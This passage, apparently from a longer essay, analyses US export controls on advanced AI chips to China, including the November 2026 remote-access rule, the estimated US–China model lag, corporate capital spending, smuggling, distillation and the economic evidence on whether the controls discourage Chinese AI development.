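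Many Chinese companies were renting computing power by then. The 2023 rule barred exporting chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered rentals, which surprised the companies involved.

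BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that explicitly addresses rentals, took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries on an American arms-embargo list. A data-centre operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later, and operators already serving them have until February 17, 2027 to get one. BIS decides case by case, and it exempts recommendation systems of the kind that online shops use. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

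The threshold for a "large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

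For comparison, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same raw speed as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 750 chips. A Chinese lab can therefore still rent enough chips in one place to slowly repeat a leading Chinese training run from two years earlier. But it can't rent the tens of thousands of chips that go into a frontier model, so the controls now seem to prevent training at that scale rather than just slow it down.

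This is an interim rule, so it applies while BIS takes comments, until January 19, 2027. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gave the original deadlines on December 2 and mentioned no amendment.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates measure the lead as the number of months between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research institute, has published several, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the software organisation Mozilla have compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best models of any kind. The most recent figures are in the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

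| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the frontier | About 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open and closed models | 4 to 8 |
| Epoch, January 2026 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch, autumn 2026 | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

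The rows for open-weight models measure the gap between countries only indirectly, because many of the best are Chinese but some are American, and Chinese companies also keep some models closed. It is safer to compare Epoch's two figures for Chinese models. Its latest estimate is about the same as its average since 2023, so three years of tightening chip controls had not visibly widened the lead by autumn 2026. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months matches Epoch's, though the two may not be independent.

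The gap also depends on the task. Stanford University's AI Index found that when users compared chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V3.1 in September 2025, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. A follower can therefore nearly match the leader in chatbot comparisons and still be well behind at the work that matters most for building the next model.

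The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier starts advancing twice as fast, a model six months behind will be twice as far behind in ability. Tom's Hardware reports that the leading public American model scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of benchmarks, and the leading Chinese one scores 47, but a recent change to the index's method slightly lowered the scores of Chinese models. Public scores also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

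None of these estimates includes the effect of the November rule, because a training run that a lab couldn't start in November would have produced a model some months later. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to nine months and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu (Z.ai) has already postponed releases. Zhipu's head, Tang Jie, had been much more confident in the summer. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

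### What Chinese companies are spending

Capital spending is the best available measure of effort, although it also pays for ordinary cloud services. Tencent's reached 81.4 billion yuan, or about $12 billion, in the three months to September 2026, up from 52.8 billion in the previous quarter. (Anadolu Agency's figure, which UA.News' *Tencent warns US chip restrictions may delay next AI model* repeats, is 65.1 billion. The difference may come from counting equipment when a company pays for it rather than when it buys it.)

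Tencent was also paying for computing power in advance. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion without the advance payments, according to the Chinese technology blog 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*. That implies about 86 billion yuan of prepayments. Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash in June to 13.7 billion of net debt by the end of September. Since the new rule, it has left some of the prepaid contracts. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that Tencent expects capital spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and fall gradually from 2028.

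Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the June quarter, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026), and 60% in the September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would exceed his announced $53 billion plan, and it raised about $10.2 billion in August by selling shares, according to cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom*.

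After the November rule, Wu said that Alibaba might lower both its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. He expects computing power in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, and domestic supply to expand after that. The possible cuts are the clearest sign so far of a large Chinese company scaling back its plans after controls were tightened. But Wu kept his goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by the 2031 financial year, which suggests that he expects the shortage to end and does not think the race is lost.

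Smaller labs are less able to wait. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have no profits from other businesses, so they depend on new models to attract investment. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Hindustan Times that for such companies "stalling out is an existential risk". If investors stop funding a lab because they decide it can't win without chips, the discouragement effect will have worked through them, however determined the lab's engineers are. Total effort might fall by less than the lab's budget, though, because Tencent or Alibaba could hire those engineers.

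Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell soon after the first controls. Stanford's AI Index puts it at $13.4 billion in 2022, $7.8 billion in 2023 and $9.3 billion in 2024, while the American figure rose from $47.4 billion to $109.1 billion. The controls may have discouraged investors, but China's whole venture-capital market was shrinking at the time, after a government campaign against its internet companies and a property slump, and Washington was restricting American investment in Chinese technology. The figures also exclude what large companies spend on their own data centres, where most of the later growth happened.

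China's main state semiconductor investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The increase was larger after the 2022 controls, but the funding rounds were already growing before them.

Domestic chips' share of the Chinese market is a popular measure of China's response, but it is easy to misread because it can rise without any extra production. If a country bought 40 domestic processors and 60 foreign ones, and the foreign supply fell to 5, the domestic share would rise to 89% while the total supply more than halved. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to the brokerage Everbright Securities. The bank UBS estimates that all domestic makers together supplied 40% in 2025 and could supply nearly 90% in 2028.

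### What American companies are spending

The United States has not relaxed its efforts as the leader. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $150 billion on capital investments in 2022 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and they plan another large increase for 2026. The race with China explains only part of this spending, since some of it went to Amazon's warehouses and much of the rest serves paying customers.

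Tencent and Alibaba together spent about $20 billion in the September 2026 quarter, compared with an average of about $100 billion a quarter for the four American companies in 2025. The comparison leaves out ByteDance, TikTok's owner and another big Chinese spender, as well as several American AI companies, but the difference is too large for these omissions to explain.

In the lottery contest, higher costs alone wouldn't produce such a difference in spending. Each side spends in proportion to how much it values the prize, whatever its costs, so a side that spends five times as much must value the prize five times as much. American companies may well expect to earn more from AI, since they have more customers abroad and can charge higher prices. The other likely reason is that Chinese companies can't buy as many chips as they would like, whereas in the model each side can buy as much progress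 as it is willing to pay for.

### How the lead leaks

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented computing power abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. Losing the rented part would probably slow progress by more than its share suggests. Until recently, Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips for training, though they have already moved much of the work of running finished models to domestic chips. Tencent told analysts that this shift protected its cloud revenue but not its next model.

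Nobody knows precisely how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Discoveries show that some chips get past the controls, but not how many. Investigators recently found some of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips in a data centre that China Telecom used, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

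Nvidia and the US government have both acted against these routes. In November 2026 Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, and on November 30 it announced technology to track its chips' locations. BIS now expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership. It has also warned countries that they could face import restrictions or lose access to chips if they tolerate evasion.

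Chinese companies will probably keep getting some computing power. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, thinks middlemen may be able to lease it in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule adds together data centres that share work, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a big training run between two linked sites. Renting small amounts at unconnected sites still appears to be legal, and would be enough for running models and for small experiments. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are also thought to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and many H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong.

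Bloomberg reported excess capacity in Southeast Asian data centres after the rule, and somebody will presumably rent it. If American labs do, a policy that slows the follower will also slightly lower the leader's costs, and in the lottery contest those lower costs speed up progress at the frontier.

Chinese labs can use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, without importing any chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train on the answers. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation, and Anthropic, as a competitor, has an interest in making the claim. American companies now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and Anthropic described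 stronger defences in October. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would roughly double without drafting, but drafting also includes learning from published research, which these defences don't prevent.

More efficient training is the hardest way around chip controls to block, because it comes from ideas. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding the purchase of the chips and all earlier experiments. Epoch estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as many chips each year. The leader can use most of these methods too, so they don't remove its advantage, but they limit how long a chip shortage can keep a follower from reaching any particular level of capability.

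Suppose both sides have equally good methods, and the leader has R times as much compute. If the follower's compute, with better methods counted as extra chips, grows g times a year, it reaches the leader's present level after

12 × ln R / ln g months.

This calculation sets R at 11, the ratio that Anthropic cited for tighter restrictions. Epoch found that the compute used to train frontier models was growing at least fourfold a year. If the follower's compute also grew fourfold a year, g would be about 11, and the follower would be about 12 months behind. If its compute stopped growing, better methods alone would take 28 months to bring it to the leader's present level, and the leader would have advanced further by then. In this calculation, stopping the growth of a follower's compute delays it much more than holding it to a small fraction of the leader's compute, which has surprisingly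 little effect. Wu's forecast of two very tight years therefore matters more for the gap than the present ratio of chips.

### Did the controls make China self-reliant?

Many critics of the controls argue that they created the competitor they were supposed to prevent, and Chinese executives and investors say similar things. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, expects the latest rule to speed up the development of domestic chips. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the new restrictions "a huge boost" to companies' determination to switch to domestic chips. Chen also wrote a widely shared post about Chinese AI models facing their darkest hour, and described the chip rules and the defences against distillation together as a "total lockdown" in the short term.

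Chinese companies' actions support some of this. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head, and expects to train mainly on such chips in 2027 and 2028. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) quotes Wu as saying that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected". DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips and moving its software away from Nvidia's.

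Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted independence in chips long before 2022. The first national chip fund dates from 2014, and a year later the government's Made in China 2025 plan made semiconductors a priority. Beijing's refusal of the H200 also suggests that removing the controls wouldn't end the push for independence. But American restrictions had already given China a reason to hurry before 2022, when they hit the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019.

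The two sides are partly talking about different actors. The Chinese state was pursuing self-reliance, while Chinese companies were buying Nvidia chips because they were better and came with software the companies' engineers knew. The controls gave the companies a reason to pursue self-reliance too. They also gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and every large customer helps a chipmaker find faults and pay for the next design. Fong, in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole*, still sees manufacturing, packaging and software as formidable hurdles for in-house chips.

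China can be self-reliant in this sense and still face a severe shortage. Tom's Hardware gives Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT a peak speed of 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Matching one Nvidia chip on that measure would take about 25 of Huawei's, plus extra electricity and connections. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were already shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and can't get the best chipmaking tools. The controls on equipment and memory are therefore hindering the self-reliance that the controls on chips encourage.

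### What the statistics show

Economists have tried to measure how American restrictions change innovation. They usually compare how innovation changes at restricted firms once the restrictions begin with how it changes at similar unrestricted firms over the same period. If patenting falls by 10% at the restricted firms and rises by 5% at the others, the estimated effect is a fall of about 15 percentage points.

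Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, found that American restrictions reduced the number and quality of affected Chinese firms' patents, mainly because those firms worked less with American inventors. Han, Jiang and Mei, in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, studied whole fields of technology, using patents to measure how separate the two countries' research had become. Greater separation was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity and stock-market value for Chinese firms. If patents reflect effort and productivity reflects progress, Chinese firms in those fields were putting in more effort but making less progress.

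The restrictions have also hurt American companies. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. Together the suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover. A chipmaker that loses a large market has less money for research, although Nvidia's enormous sales elsewhere since 2023 make this a small concern for AI chips.

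These studies mostly cover restrictions from before October 2022, many of them on individual companies, so they are indirect evidence about a ban on a whole class of chips. Comparing restricted firms with their peers is also imperfect, because the US government tends to restrict firms that are advancing quickly, and these might keep patenting more than their peers even if the restrictions hurt them. Unrestricted firms may also change their plans for fear of being next. Chinese local governments have long subsidized patents, so patent counts are a poor measure of effort or progress.

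### Unable to spend, or unwilling?

We can't observe how China would have fared without the 2022 controls. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first rules and made AI look far more valuable to everyone, which could hide a real effect of the controls. In the lottery contest, this would be like doubling the prize from 100 to 200 while the controls double the follower's costs.

| | Follower's spending | Follower's progress |
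|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 25 |
| Bigger prize, no controls | 50 | 50 |
| Bigger prize, with controls | 44.4 | 22.2 |

The controls would have cut the follower's spending by 11% and its progress by more than half, compared with having no controls. Its spending would still have risen by 78% between the first and last rows, so anyone who compared only those rows would wrongly conclude that the controls had provoked it to spend more. The rise in Chinese spending since 2022 is therefore weak evidence against the discouragement effect, and the steady gap in months is weak evidence that the controls did nothing.

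Even a proven fall in spending wouldn't show that the follower was discouraged. A company that thinks it will lose leaves affordable chips unbought, while one that can't get enough chips pays above-market prices, joins queues, borrows money and looks for substitutes. Most of what large Chinese companies have done looks like a response to shortage, including Tencent's prepayments, Alibaba's share sale, the stockpiling and the smuggling. If Alibaba does cut its capital spending, a shortage of things to buy will be enough to explain it.

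The distinction between a shortage and discouragement matters because a company that has been waiting for chips will spend heavily as soon as it can get them, whereas a discouraged one might not. But a buyer that turns down available chips isn't always discouraged. China refused the H200, which was better than most of what its own industry could make, to strengthen that industry. The decision slowed China's AI progress for the time being, but it didn't show that China had lost interest in the race.

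The November rule may produce better evidence than the earlier ones did, partly because its timing was influenced by a scandal over Nvidia's connections with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and not only by Chinese progress. After the February deadline, researchers could compare Chinese labs that relied heavily on chips rented abroad with labs that had their own, and check whether the renters cut back on engineers and data as well as compute. They would have to account for the renters' new demand for domestic chips, which will raise costs even for labs that never rented abroad.
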